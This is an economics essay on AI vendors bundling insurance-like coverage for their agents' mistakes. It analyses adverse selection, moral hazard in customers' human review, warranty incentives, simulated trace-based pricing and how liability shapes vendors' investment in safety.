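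If the vendor could charge each customer its own expected loss, the total would be $2,900. The documents and support users would get cheap coverage, but the payments users would face a $3,000 charge and not adopt the product.

Next, suppose a rival sells an equally good agent without coverage. A documents user gains $1,080 a year by switching, and a support user gains $600. If the documents users leave first, the average expected loss of the remaining customers is $1,750, so the covered product's price rises to that amount and the support users have even more reason to leave. Once they do, the price would have to be $3,000, but the payments users will pay at most $2,500, so they leave too and the covered product fails.

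Whether and how fast this happens depends on how good the rival's product is. If it is worth $700 a year less to everyone than the vendor's, the documents users still switch, but the support users stay until the price rises to $1,750. If it is worth $1,100 less, everybody stays. A vendor whose model is much better, or expensive for customers to replace, could therefore hold together a pool that would collapse if it sold the coverage separately.

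When the covered product fails here, the total net gain returns to $2,780 because the payments users stop using an agent that loses more than it earns, so the failure is not necessarily a bad outcome. In the usual theory, by contrast, the collapse of an insurance pool only deprives people of insurance they would have valued. The result would also be different if the losses from payments fell mainly on third parties who never claimed, because the payments users would then adopt the agent with or without coverage.

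### How often pools collapse

When Harvard University cut its subsidy for its most generous health plan, the healthiest members moved to cheaper plans. This raised the average cost of covering those who stayed, so more people left, and the plan eventually collapsed.

The AAirpass is a closer parallel to a flat software subscription. American Airlines began selling it in 1981 for $250,000, and it gave the holder unlimited travel. The pass lost money, so American kept raising the price, and each increase drove away only the customers who flew the least.

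These stories may be famous partly because they are rare. Siegelman searched the JSTOR archive of academic journals for documented "death spirals", as economists call such collapses, and found only one besides Harvard's. Several other studies had looked for one and concluded that none had occurred. Many customers stay with the insurance they first chose even when a better option appears. Selection may do more damage at the start, by keeping a product from getting established. SafetyNet, a start-up that paid up to $9,000 to people who lost their jobs, made new customers wait six months before they could claim, but many employees can apparently foresee a layoff more than six months ahead.

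I expect inertia to affect AI vendors' customers less when they first buy a product than when they renew. A business that compares several agents before signing a contract can see their prices. Once it has connected one of them to its own systems, it may tolerate overpriced coverage for years.

### The precedent of product liability

Product law has had a version of built-in coverage for decades. If a manufacturer has to compensate anyone injured by its ladders, the price of each ladder includes part of that cost. A household that uses its ladder twice a year pays the same amount toward it as a roofer.

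In 1987 George Priest of Yale Law School argued that courts had in effect forced manufacturers to sell insurance with every product. Liability insurance had become expensive and scarce. Priest's companion article, *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*, mentions that the premium for the city of Mississauga, Ontario, doubled while its coverage fell from $15 million to $7 million. Priest blamed unravelling, in which wider liability raised premiums and the lowest-risk buyers left the insurance pool. He thought consumers could insure themselves against accidents more efficiently through their own health, disability and life policies, and that manufacturers should pay only when negligent. Siegelman notes that Priest's evidence for the unravelling was largely anecdotal.

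Hanson and Logue (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, replied that Priest's argument depends on consumers' own insurers charging people according to the risks of the products they use. Health and life insurers rarely adjust a premium for which products someone buys, how many, or how carefully they use them. A man with health insurance can buy a dangerous ladder and his premium stays the same, so other policyholders pay most of the expected cost. If the manufacturer is liable, the ladder's price reflects its danger, and he has a reason to choose a safer one. But he still pays the same price as a careless neighbour who buys the same ladder. Hanson and Logue concede that car insurance may sort people by risk reasonably well.

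Either side can be right about AI products, depending on the insurance the customer would otherwise have. If most insurers asked about an agent's authority before setting terms, as Cowbell does, a business that automated its payments would pay for the extra risk itself, and Priest's objection to tied coverage would be strong. But an older general liability policy that doesn't mention AI costs the same whether the agent drafts payments or sends them. Including coverage in the agent's price improves on that, because at least the businesses that use the agent pay for its mistakes. If the customer's own policy excludes AI, the customer bears the loss, and the businesses in the example that would use the agent for payments don't adopt it.

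In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld raises a related objection to making AI companies strictly liable (liable even without fault). Injured people often have health insurance already. If the AI company's liability insurer covers the same injuries, the public buys that coverage twice, the second time through higher product prices. Strict liability would then leave people worse off unless it made AI enough safer to justify the extra cost. This objection is serious for medical bills but weaker for a traveller whom a chatbot has misled about a refund, since few people have insurance against that.

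### When careful customers want coverage most

In some insurance markets, lower-risk customers want more coverage than higher-risk ones, the reverse of the cases discussed so far. This can happen because people differ in how much they dislike risk as well as in how much of it they face. Marginal Revolution's *Advantageous Selection* (2026) gives the example of life insurance. People who buy a lot of it also tend to eat well, exercise and see a doctor, so insurers charge less per dollar of coverage for large policies.

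Advantageous selection occurs when the people who buy more coverage are also the lower risks. Economists disagree about its causes, which may include general ability as well as caution. Among buyers of AI, a hospital or bank whose lawyers insist on an indemnity might also have a review committee and many restrictions on what its agents may do. A start-up that gives its agent access to all its systems may not read the indemnity clause.

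*Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) shows that this pattern can leave too many customers insured. Suppose a careful business expects to lose $400 a year and would pay up to $1,300 for coverage. A reckless one expects to lose $1,000, does not mind risk, and would pay no more than that. If each policy costs $200 to administer, the pooled price is $900 and both buy. The reckless business gets coverage that is worth $1,000 to it but costs $1,200 to provide, because the careful business brings down the price. The paper finds that in a market like this a tax on insurance can drive out the reckless customers without making anyone worse off. Finkelstein likewise notes that adverse selection leaves too few people insured, while advantageous selection combined with administrative costs leaves too many.

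Caution has to be very strong to outweigh large differences in risk. In the three-group example, a documents user with an equally good uncovered alternative would pay the pooled $1,200 only if it valued coverage at 12 times its expected loss. A support user would have to value it at 2.4 times its expected loss. If the three expected losses were $100, $150 and $200, the pooled price would be $150, and even the safest group would stay if it valued coverage at 1.5 times its expected loss. Advantageous selection therefore seems more likely for copyright indemnities, where the customer's use affects the risk less, than for coverage of agents' mistakes.

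### When the vendor knows more than the customer

All of these theories assume that the customer knows its own risk better than the seller does. But a bank that has just bought its first AI agent may have little idea how often they make mistakes, while the vendor has seen thousands of agents at work.

In *Inverse selection*, Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026) study a market where the customer and the insurer each know something the other does not. The customer knows one fact about itself, and the insurer knows from its data how that fact correlates with a second one that nobody can observe directly in a particular customer. In their health insurance example, the first fact is a person's habits and the second is a hidden physical vulnerability.

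Something similar could happen with payment agents. Suppose half of all businesses let the agent send payments and half let it only draft them, and that half of all businesses have messy records, though none can tell whether its own are messy by an agent's standards. Expected yearly losses might be:

| | Tidy records | Messy records |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent drafts payments | $100 | $1,100 |
| Agent sends payments | $300 | $1,300 |

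A business that only lets its agent draft payments will probably think of itself as low-risk. It is right if 40% of such businesses have messy records, compared with 60% of those that let the agent send payments. Average losses are then $500 for businesses that only draft and $900 for the others. But if businesses are cautious because their records are messy, the shares might be 80% and 20%, and the average losses would be $900 and $500. With shares of 60% and 40%, both groups expect to lose $700, and what a customer knows about itself doesn't help predict its losses.

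In Brunnermeier and colleagues' model, the insurer profits most in that last case, because it no longer has to give anything up to get customers to reveal their risk. An insurer with better data therefore wants to tailor its policies closely, but the policies may show customers what the data show. The insurer does best by revealing which group is riskier in some cases and obscuring it in others. It earns even more if customers draw no conclusions from the policies it offers.

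Brunnermeier and colleagues mostly consider a monopoly insurer. When they add competing insurers that lack its data, customers and the market as a whole do better. Forcing the insurer to publish its data also helps customers, but reduces the insurer's profit by more than customers gain.

I think AI vendors probably have part of this advantage. A vendor can often see what its agents do, at least where its contracts allow it. But it usually can't see how much money is in the account the agent controls or whether an employee checks the payments afterwards, both of which the customer knows. A vendor with good data would also be tempted to offer generous coverage only to customers it expects never to make a claim.

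### Safety features that attract risky customers

A vendor could respond to expensive customers by making them safer. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) considers insurers that can reduce a customer's risk as well as price it, but finds that the best prevention package may attract the people most likely to need it.

Suppose that, before any rival appears, the vendor of the covered product adds a service that checks every payment. The service costs $600 a year per payments user and cuts that user's expected loss from $3,000 to $1,000. Payments use is now worthwhile, since the agent earns $2,500 and the losses and checks total $1,600. The pooled price falls to about $733. But if the service also attracts payments users from other vendors, perhaps because it saves them the embarrassment of a misdirected payment, the vendor loses about $867 on each new one, who costs $1,600 and pays only the pooled price.

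Chan describes a trilemma in which competition may force insurers to weaken prevention, stop sorting customers into different plans, or subsidise high-risk customers. If insurers weaken prevention and customers cannot buy it elsewhere, society suffers more avoidable losses.

The selection problem arises only when high-risk customers value the prevention more than others do. A fall in the insurer's claims does not cause it, and broader coverage can encourage prevention because the insurer keeps more of the savings. For an AI vendor, this suggests that offering a more reliable model that every customer values carries little danger of attracting a riskier mix of customers, while adding a feature that interests only businesses with dangerous uses carries more.

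### A simulation of covered AI agents

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for coverage of AI agents in detail. It uses scenarios based on public incidents and assigns a dollar value to each failure by fixed rules, because no body of insurance claims against AI agents exists yet. The results are useful for comparing ways of pricing, but the dollar amounts are not estimates of what coverage would cost.

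The simulation covers 25,000 episodes, each of which combines a customer, a task and a trace, the log of what the agent did. Xu and colleagues gave the customers four profiles:

| Customer profile | Average value of assets at risk | Exposure of live systems (score) | Cost of one review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read-only | $2,000 | 0.05 | $20 |
| Coding | $35,000 | 0.35 | $80 |
| Financial operations | $250,000 | 0.65 | $220 |
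| Support | $12,000 | 0.45 | $45 |

They calculate the expected claim cost of an episode as

p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is a discount for how clearly the log shows that the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share of the loss the customer keeps. The last part is the average loss S after subtracting the deductible D, up to the limit C.

Flat pricing charges every user the same amount. Usage-based pricing accounts for the customer's profile and the type of task, and trace-based pricing also uses the log. Xu and colleagues compared the prices with the expected losses and found that the flat price was off by an average of $17,700 per episode. Usage-based pricing was more accurate, and trace-based pricing reduced the average error to $569.

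The flat price is so far off because one kind of work accounts for nearly all the expected cost. The last column of this table compares each task with the four-task average of $19,900.

| Task | Chance of a claim | Average loss if there is one | Expected cost, full coverage | Compared with a flat $19,900 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $300 | Pays $19,600 too much |
| Web and support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 | Pays $18,600 too much |
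| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 | Pays $17,000 too much |
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,200 | Pays $55,300 too little |

This agrees with the main result that customers with little exposure overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial users receive a subsidy of up to $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers then leave, so financial users make up a growing share of those who remain, and the flat price rises towards the cost of covering them.

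Nobody would pay $19,900 to insure a document search with an expected loss of $300, so a real vendor would never have those customers to lose. The price depends on the assumption that a quarter of all tasks are financial. If 1% were financial and the rest were evenly divided among the other task types, the same figures would give a flat price of about $2,200. Document search users would still pay several times their expected loss, but they would overpay by about a tenth as much.

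The accuracy of trace-based pricing is also partly due to how Xu and colleagues built the simulation. They drew a hidden probability of failure for each episode and then generated the log from it, so the logs were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, their risk score distinguished failed tasks from successful ones only moderately well, scoring 0.637 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. Two experts later reviewed 300 of the real episodes, and the second accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. This supports the logic of the labels but does not show that the dollar amounts are right.

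Better pricing can also backfire when it separates only some of the customers. Finkelstein gives an example with three types of people:

- 10% cost $20 to insure and would pay $30
- 60% cost $5 and would pay $20
- 30% cost $4 and would pay $7.50

At a single price of $6.20, all three groups buy. If the insurer can identify only the middle group and charges it $5, the price for the other two groups rises to $8. The group that is cheapest to insure then drops out, even though its members value coverage at more than it costs the insurer to provide. An AI vendor that prices by industry, without knowing what each customer's agent is allowed to do, could make the same mistake.

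Even a perfectly accurate price does not prevent a loss. When Xu and colleagues moved from flat to trace-based pricing, the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes stayed exactly the same, because the new pricing changed only who paid. They reduced that loss by using the logs to decide when to intervene. In a test on 1,000 real coding logs, again with losses assigned by rule, their system stopped the agent for somebody to review its next action, or moved the work to a safe test environment, whenever the expected saving in claims exceeded the cost of intervening. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72%, to about $3,100, and affected 18.8% of episodes. A simpler rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of episodes and left the average at about $5,000.

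One example from Xu and colleagues shows why so few interruptions can be enough. An agent has to repair how a program reads dates and then update a company's live database. It takes ten steps, six of which only search or read files. The estimated chance of failure is 5.9% after the eighth step. It rises to 22.6% at the ninth, when the agent rewrites the live records without a trial run. They put the premium for insuring that risk at $12,324. A reviewer who stepped in before the ninth step could avoid most of that risk for the cost of an engineer's time.

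Xu and colleagues also estimate how much built-in coverage must raise adoption to pay for itself, by dividing its cost per customer by the yearly value of a contract. If customers bear 20% of each loss, adoption would need to rise by 10.4 percentage points for a coding start-up, 34.3 for a financial provider and 43 for a general platform. A deductible and a lower limit would reduce the last two figures to 19.8 and 25.9. Xu and colleagues assume that a rise of more than 35 points is unlikely, but nobody has measured how many businesses adopt an AI product because it comes with coverage.

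The calculation also treats the extra customers as no riskier than the existing ones. In the three-group example, however, every extra customer is a payments user, who pays $1,200 for the coverage and costs the vendor $3,000.

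## How coverage changes the way customers use the product

Coverage can raise a vendor's costs even if it attracts no risky customers, because existing customers may take less care once someone else pays for the product's mistakes. The airline in the earlier example had a reason to stop reviewing unusual refunds once it was covered, and it could relax other precautions too.

### What a covered customer can relax

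*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of human review. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and checks overall results. An airline could move its refund staff from "in the loop" to "over the loop" without changing its software.

A covered customer could let an AI agent send refunds that it previously only drafted, or handle larger ones. The customer might install a new version of the model without first testing it on old cases. Its staff might not bother to report a strange reply that cost nothing, even though the vendor could have used the report to fix a fault that affects every customer.

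Review and testing mostly change how often the agent fails, while a spending limit changes how much each failure costs. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) also separates care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from activity, such as how many miles they drive. (Trout works at AIUC, which sells AI insurance.) Giving an agent more tasks increases activity and can raise losses even if the customer supervises each task as closely as before.

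Coverage may lead customers to report more failures, because they are paid only for failures they report. But it gives them no reason to report near misses or losses smaller than the deductible.

### When skipping a review is wasteful

Suppose that having a person review a task costs $2 and cuts the chance of a $500 loss from 1% to 0.2%. The review saves an expected $4:

(1% − 0.2%) × $500 = $4.

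A review that costs $2 and prevents $4 in losses is worth doing. A fully covered customer skips it anyway, because the customer would pay the $2 and the vendor would save the $4. If the customer bears half of any loss, the review saves the customer $2, which covers its cost, so a customer who bears at least half has reason to keep it.

If the possible loss is only $100, the same review saves 80 cents and still costs $2, so skipping it is efficient, whoever pays for the loss. The review is worth its cost once the possible loss reaches $250.

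Some businesses without coverage will review the $100 tasks too, perhaps because a manager expects blame for any mistake. Suppose one of them reviews 9,000 tasks a year with $100 at stake and 1,000 with $500 at stake. After it gets full coverage, it stops reviewing any of them. Expected claims rise fivefold, from $2,800 to $14,000, which looks alarming to the vendor. But the business saves $20,000 on reviews, so the total cost of reviews and claims falls by $8,800. It would have fallen by another $2,000 if the business had kept reviewing the $500 tasks.

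A vendor therefore cannot tell from rising claims alone whether its customers have become careless or have stopped wasting staff time. Ericson, Jaspersen and Sydnor describe the same ambiguity in health economics. Researchers there use "moral hazard" for any change in spending that follows insurance, and often also assume that people value the extra spending at less than it costs. Xu and colleagues argue that businesses should use human oversight where it reduces expected claims and very large losses, rather than keep it by default to protect themselves from liability. Coverage can help businesses do this if it lets a nervous manager stop reviewing the $100 tasks.

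More harm can come from the tasks that a covered customer hands over in the first place. Suppose the agent saves $4 of staff time on each task, with the same failure rates as before:

| Loss if the task fails | Best use of the agent | Net gain | Use by a fully covered customer | Net gain |
|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| $100 | No review | $3 | No review | $3 |
| $500 | Review | $1 | No review | −$1 |
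| $2,000 | Leave the task to staff | $0 | No review | −$16 |

A customer who has to bear half of each loss will go back to reviewing the $500 tasks, but will still give the agent some tasks where the stakes are too high. With $1,500 at risk, even a reviewed task loses $1 on balance, yet the customer gains 50 cents by giving it to the agent.

Customers may have some reason to be careful even under full coverage. If each mistaken refund also costs the airline $250 in goodwill that the vendor does not cover, the $2 review is still worth paying for.

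### Why full coverage is usually too much

Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) finds that when an insurer cannot observe the customer's care, the best policy covers part of the loss. Parra and Winter's *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (2023) gives a general version of the argument, which is easiest to follow when there is only one possible loss.

Let L be the loss, I the insurance payment, w the customer's wealth and r the premium. The customer can reduce the probability of the loss by an amount a, at a personal cost v(a) that rises faster as a increases. Let u(x) be how much the customer values having wealth x. Once the premium is fixed, the customer takes care up to the point where

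u(w − r) − u(w − r − L + I) = v′(a).

The left side is how much worse off a loss would leave the customer, and the right side is the cost of a little more care. If the insurer pays the whole loss, I equals L and the left side is zero, so the customer takes no care.

Cutting full coverage slightly is always an improvement, but some coverage is still better than none. A fully covered customer is equally well off with or without a loss, so bearing a few dollars of it adds almost no unwelcome risk. It also gives the customer a reason to be careful, which lowers the premium. For a risk-averse customer with no coverage, the first few dollars of insurance provide valuable protection. They also make the customer slightly less careful, but this costs the insurer almost nothing when it pays so little of the loss.

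This argument relies on the customer being able to adjust care in small steps. The $2 review is all or nothing, so cutting coverage from 100% to 90% would leave the customer with more risk and still no reason to do the review. Partial coverage would be unnecessary if the insurer could observe every precaution and write it into the contract, but a clause requiring review helps only if someone can check that the reviewer is paying attention.

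The form of the retention also matters. Parra and Winter explain that a deductible works best when care affects only the probability of a loss. When care affects only the size of a loss, the best policy pays small losses in full and leaves the customer with part of the larger ones. A customer using an AI product can affect both. A $250 deductible gives an airline enough reason to review a $500 refund, but no additional reason to stop its agent from sending $50,000, because the airline would pay $250 either way. Paying a percentage of the loss would give the airline a reason to prevent the larger error.

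Liability coverage may need a smaller deductible or percentage share than coverage for a customer's own losses. In *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, Danzon finds that when the law makes people pay only for harm caused by negligence, the best policy is unlikely to include an automatic deductible or percentage share. On this view, the airline should pay a larger share of the cost when its own database is deleted than when a traveller claims negligence.

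### Reviewers who get out of practice

An airline that drops its reviewers may struggle to bring them back. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models professional firms, such as radiology groups and translation agencies, that use AI and promise to compensate clients for its errors. A firm whose staff can still catch those errors pays less compensation, so it has a reason to keep its staff in practice.

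Insurance weakens that reason in two ways. The insurer charges a markup on expected losses, and if it charges every firm in the profession the same rate, the capable firm also subsidises the others. In Bauer's model, this pooled price therefore lowers the return to being good at oversight. An insurer that audits training logs, practice drills and staffing rosters can remove the subsidy, though the markup remains.

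Bauer's paper is theoretical, but there is some evidence for the loss of skill it assumes. It cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that experienced endoscopists became worse at detecting adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) after using AI routinely. If a business restarts its reviews after losing coverage, its staff might similarly miss more than they used to.

### When the vendor can also take care

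Large firms are often nearly indifferent to losses of a few hundred dollars, so they gain little from being protected against them. The main reason to cover such a customer may be to give the vendor an incentive to improve the product.

In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, Cooper and Ross (1985) study this two-sided problem. The seller chooses the product's quality, the buyer chooses how carefully to use it, and neither can observe the other's choice. Coricelli and Luini explain in *Double Moral Hazard* that Cooper and Ross assume neither side minds risk, so the warranty serves only to create incentives.

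If the warranty covers a share s of a loss L, preventing a failure saves the seller sL and the buyer (1 − s)L. The seller has the full incentive to prevent failures only if s = 1, and the buyer only if s = 0, so no split of the loss gives both of them the full incentive.

Suppose the agent in the review example also has a fault that reviewers cannot detect, such as paying a correct refund twice. The vendor could spend $3 per task on a fix that would save another $4 in expected losses. It will do so only if it bears at least 75% of the loss, and the customer will review the task only if it bears at least 50%. With an even split, the customer reviews the task but the vendor doesn't fix the fault. At 75% coverage, the vendor fixes the fault but the customer doesn't review. Doing both would be worth $3 per task, compared with $2 for the review alone and $1 for the fix alone.

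Economists have suggested ways around this. Coricelli and Luini describe work by Kambhu in which a third party makes the ideal outcome possible because the buyer and seller no longer have to split a fixed sum. For example, the customer could bear its own $500 loss while the vendor paid $500 to the third party. Both would then have the full incentive to prevent failures, but also a shared interest in hiding them. Reputation can help without a third party, because a vendor that would lose future sales after a failure has a reason to fix its product even when the customer bears most of the loss.

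The result also depends on how product quality and the buyer's care interact. When better quality makes the buyer's care more useful, or doesn't affect its usefulness, a partial warranty leaves both sides doing too little. When better quality makes care less useful, so that the two are substitutes, Cooper and Ross's results are ambiguous. Human review and a reliable agent are probably substitutes in many cases. If the vendor cut the chance of a $500 failure from 1% to 0.3%, a reviewer who still caught 80% of failures would save an average of $1.20 per review, and the customer would be right to stop paying $2 for it.

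Limiting how long coverage lasts is another partial solution. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, consider a product whose quality the seller fixes at the start, while the buyer has to look after it for years. Under certain conditions, generous coverage that soon ends can give both sides the right incentives. This approach suits AI products less well because vendors keep changing their models after the sale. A vendor could offer extra coverage for a few weeks after each update, but some customers might then skip their own tests of the new version.

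Coricelli and Luini tested warranties in a small laboratory market with students at the University of Siena. Participants bid for a durable good without knowing its quality, and the winner then decided each period whether to pay for maintenance. Buyers chose high effort 82% of the time for high-quality goods and 67% of the time for poor ones. A warranty encouraged maintenance of the high-quality goods and discouraged it for the poor ones. If AI customers behave similarly, coverage would reduce care most where the agent is least reliable. But effort in the experiment meant maintaining a good to make it last, which was more worthwhile when the good was better, whereas a better AI agent may make customers' effort less worthwhile.

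A vendor that leaves half the loss with its customer also can't be sure the customer will bear that half. *Why Do We Observe Minimal Warranties?* shows that consumers who buy an extended warranty from an independent insurer raise the manufacturer's costs under its own warranty, because they take less care. Parra and Winter's standard model rules this out by assuming that each customer has only one insurance contract. An airline with built-in coverage could buy a separate AI policy that pays its share of the loss, and it would then have little reason to review anything.

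### Customers who expect to be less careful

So far, every customer has responded to coverage in the same way. Suppose instead that two businesses use the same agent for tasks with $500 at stake and have identical records because both now review every task. A regulator requires the first to keep reviewing them all, but the second will stop as soon as it has full coverage.

| Per task | Must keep reviewing | Will stop reviewing |
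|---|---:|---:|
| Expected loss the customer avoids | $1 | $1 |
| Review cost the customer avoids | $0 | $2 |
| Value of coverage to the customer | $1 | $3 |
| Vendor's expected claim cost | $1 | $5 |

The vendor cannot tell the two businesses apart by their past losses. If it charges both the average cost of $3, the first business refuses the coverage because it costs less than that to cover. The vendor is left with the second, which pays $3 and costs $5 to cover.

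This is selection on moral hazard, and the best-known evidence for it comes from health insurance. *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2013) uses employee records from one firm, the aluminium producer Alcoa. In 2004 Alcoa began replacing its health plans with new ones that made employees pay more of their own costs. Alcoa could switch unionised workers only when their union's contract expired, so the study could compare workers who had switched with those who were still waiting. The main sample had about 4,000 workers a year from 28 unions.

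Using data through 2006, they estimate that the new set of plans reduced annual medical spending by about $590 per employee. To find out who was responding, they built a model in which a person's spending is

m = λ + ω(1 − c).

Here c is the share of the bill the person pays, λ is what the person would spend without insurance, and ω is the additional spending under full insurance. Ordinary adverse selection happens when people with a high λ choose more coverage, and selection on moral hazard happens when people with a high ω choose more coverage.

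Employees differed greatly in how they responded to coverage. Moving everyone from the plan with no deductible to one with a high deductible ($3,000 for a family) would cut spending by an average of $348, but the median cut would be only $48 and the standard deviation would be $749. A minority of employees would therefore account for most of the savings.

Employees whose spending rose most with coverage also preferred more coverage. Einav and colleagues set prices so that 10% of the sample would choose the high-deductible plan. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of moral hazard made a person about 23 percentage points less likely to choose it, compared with 24 points for the same move in health risk. The 10% who chose it would reduce their spending by only about $130 each, compared with about $350 each if everyone had to switch.

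If an AI vendor offers a discount to customers who accept a large retention, the ones who accept may be those who would have reviewed the agent's work anyway. The vendor would then give up revenue and see little reduction in claims. Finkelstein notes that better monitoring can reduce selection as well as moral hazard. If the vendor could detect that a customer had stopped reviewing and charge that customer more, customers who planned to stop would have less reason to seek out the coverage.

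The Alcoa numbers don't apply directly to AI. In health insurance, moral hazard usually means using more medical care when it is cheaper, and Einav and colleagues do not study whether insured people take less care of their health. Alcoa's employees also chose among plans that differed only in how they shared costs, while AI products differ in accuracy, price and much else.

The same pattern would appear among AI customers only if they differed substantially in how much they would relax their checks and knew this before buying. The savings would also have to be large enough to affect which product they chose. A business that has already budgeted for fewer reviewers probably meets these conditions. One that lets its checks lapse gradually over a year probably doesn't, because it didn't choose the coverage with that in mind. Cautious businesses that value coverage and keep reviewing would weaken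 the pattern further.

### People who know that somebody will pay

Coverage can also change how third parties behave. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, calls this "claimant hazard". People may target someone who has insurance, collude with the policyholder, or bring a weak case hoping the insurer will settle to avoid the cost of defending it.

A chatbot makes it easier for customers to get an unjustified promise by asking repeatedly. Suppose an airline's chatbot has a 1% chance of promising an unjustified refund each time a traveller asks. If each attempt is independent, a traveller who rephrases the request 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting the promise. A human employee would get suspicious long before the fiftieth attempt, but a chatbot that treats each conversation as new might not.

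Without coverage, the airline has a good reason to look through the conversation and refuse to pay, but with full coverage it can honour the promise at no cost and keep a passenger happy. The vendor can therefore lose money even if the airline and the traveller don't conspire. The vendor may also prefer to pay a $600 claim if contesting it would cost $2,000 in legal and staff time, but people who hear about the payment may try the same thing. Critics of cyber insurance have a similar worry about ransom payments by insured firms.

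A business can keep its own liability policy fairly private, but a vendor advertises built-in coverage to win customers, so potential claimants can learn about it too. This publicity also helps people with good claims, such as a traveller who was misled and would otherwise have given up. An increase in claims could therefore come from people with weak claims or people with good ones.

Parsons suggests that insurance may also influence courts. In a 1994 British case, a judge awarded damages to a young intruder whom an 82-year-old man had shot at his garden shed. The judge noted that the man was insured, and Parsons asks whether the judge would have been as ready to hold an uninsured man liable. A tribunal that knows a large AI vendor will pay might likewise be more willing to rule against a small business, though one anecdote is weak evidence that this happens.

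### What experiments have tested

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people supervise AI less closely when a vendor or insurer pays for its mistakes. The closest research examines how well people supervise AI and how responsible they are for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026), for example, studied how decision support affects moral responsibility by having participants monitor an autonomous delivery drone. Feeling less responsible might make someone less careful, but it is not the same as having insurance.

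Other experiments raise doubts about how much protection a review gives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 study in which Green and Chen asked people to make decisions about criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer-generated risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and people tended to anchor on it. If reviewers of an AI agent also tend to accept its answer, the $2 review might cut the chance of a $500 loss only from 1% to 0.7%. It would then save $1.50 on average, less than it costs, so a customer who dropped it after getting coverage would be acting sensibly.

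A vendor could measure the effect of coverage by introducing it as customers' contracts came up for renewal, much as Alcoa did with its health plans when union contracts expired. The vendor could then check its logs to see whether newly covered customers approved fewer actions by hand, or raised their agents' spending limits more, than customers still waiting to renew. To distinguish carelessness from useful automation, the vendor would also need to know what a failure on each task would cost and how many failures the reviewers had been catching.

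## When expected claims make a vendor invest in safety

A promise to pay for an AI product's mistakes can make customers less careful, but it also makes the vendor, which can fix the product, pay part of the losses. Whether the vendor then makes the product safer depends on how large that part is and how much the fix would cost.

### The vendor's decision

Suppose a vendor's customers expect to lose $400 million a year to the product's mistakes, and the vendor could halve those losses by spending $50 million a year on alignment work. Spending $50 million to prevent $200 million in losses is worthwhile overall. But the vendor compares the $50 million only with its own savings.

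Let D be the yearly expected loss that the work prevents, c its yearly cost, and f the share of that loss the vendor's promise covers. The work then reduces claims by fD. An insurer may have taken over a share r of the claims for a premium that stays the same however safe the product is. The vendor saves nothing on that share, so it invests when

f(1 − r)D ≥ c.

In the example, D is $200 million and c is $50 million, so f(1 − r) has to be at least 25%. Here is how five different promises would work out:

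| Promise | f | r | f(1 − r) | Yearly saving | Does the work pay? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All losses, no insurer | 100% | 0% | 100% | $200 million | Yes |
| Half of losses, 40% of claims insured at a flat premium | 50% | 40% | 30% | $60 million | Yes |
| All losses, 80% of claims insured at a flat premium | 100% | 80% | 20% | $40 million | No |
| Losses up to 12 months' fees | 12% | 0% | 12% | $24 million | No |
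| Copyright claims only | 5% | 0% | 5% | $10 million | No |

The 12% is the airline's $30,000 in annual fees divided by the $250,000 it loses when its refund agent fails. The copyright figure assumes that copyright claims make up 5% of losses and that the safety work reduces them as much as it reduces other losses.

A premium that responds even partly to safety can change the result. In the third row, the work saves the insurer $160 million. If the insurer passed on half of that through a lower premium, the vendor's total saving would rise to $120 million.

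The condition leaves out customers who notice the improvement and pay more for it. The vendor that covers losses up to 12 months' fees needs another $26 million to justify the work, about 15% of the $176 million its customers would save. It would have to recover that amount through higher prices or extra sales. A vendor might therefore do the work without promising to cover losses if customers can easily see how reliable its product is, so coverage adds most when they can't.

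A vendor's size also matters, because much alignment work costs about the same however many people use the model. If four equal vendors shared these customers, the work would prevent only $50 million of losses for each. Since it would still cost each vendor $50 million, it would be worth paying for only if the vendor bore all of those losses. Trout likewise finds that when safety research is a fixed cost that companies pay in advance, more competitors mean a smaller return for each company.

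### Liability that comes without a promise

A court can also order a vendor to compensate people its product harms, even if the vendor never promised to. This liability adds to f, and the vendor can't remove it by withdrawing an indemnity.

In the United States, expected legal claims often add little to a vendor's incentive to invest in safety. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the only clearly available route is negligence, which requires the injured person to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. If OpenAI did the standard testing and somebody got around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, it probably wouldn't be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. A developer that already meets the usual standard therefore saves little in legal claims by doing better.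 Weil wants courts to hold developers of advanced AI liable however careful they were, as they do people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon go further for some kinds of harm. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some guides, including one from Product Law Perspective (2026), give 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026. Products already on sale stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. That exception could matter a great deal for AI vendors, since they change their models often.

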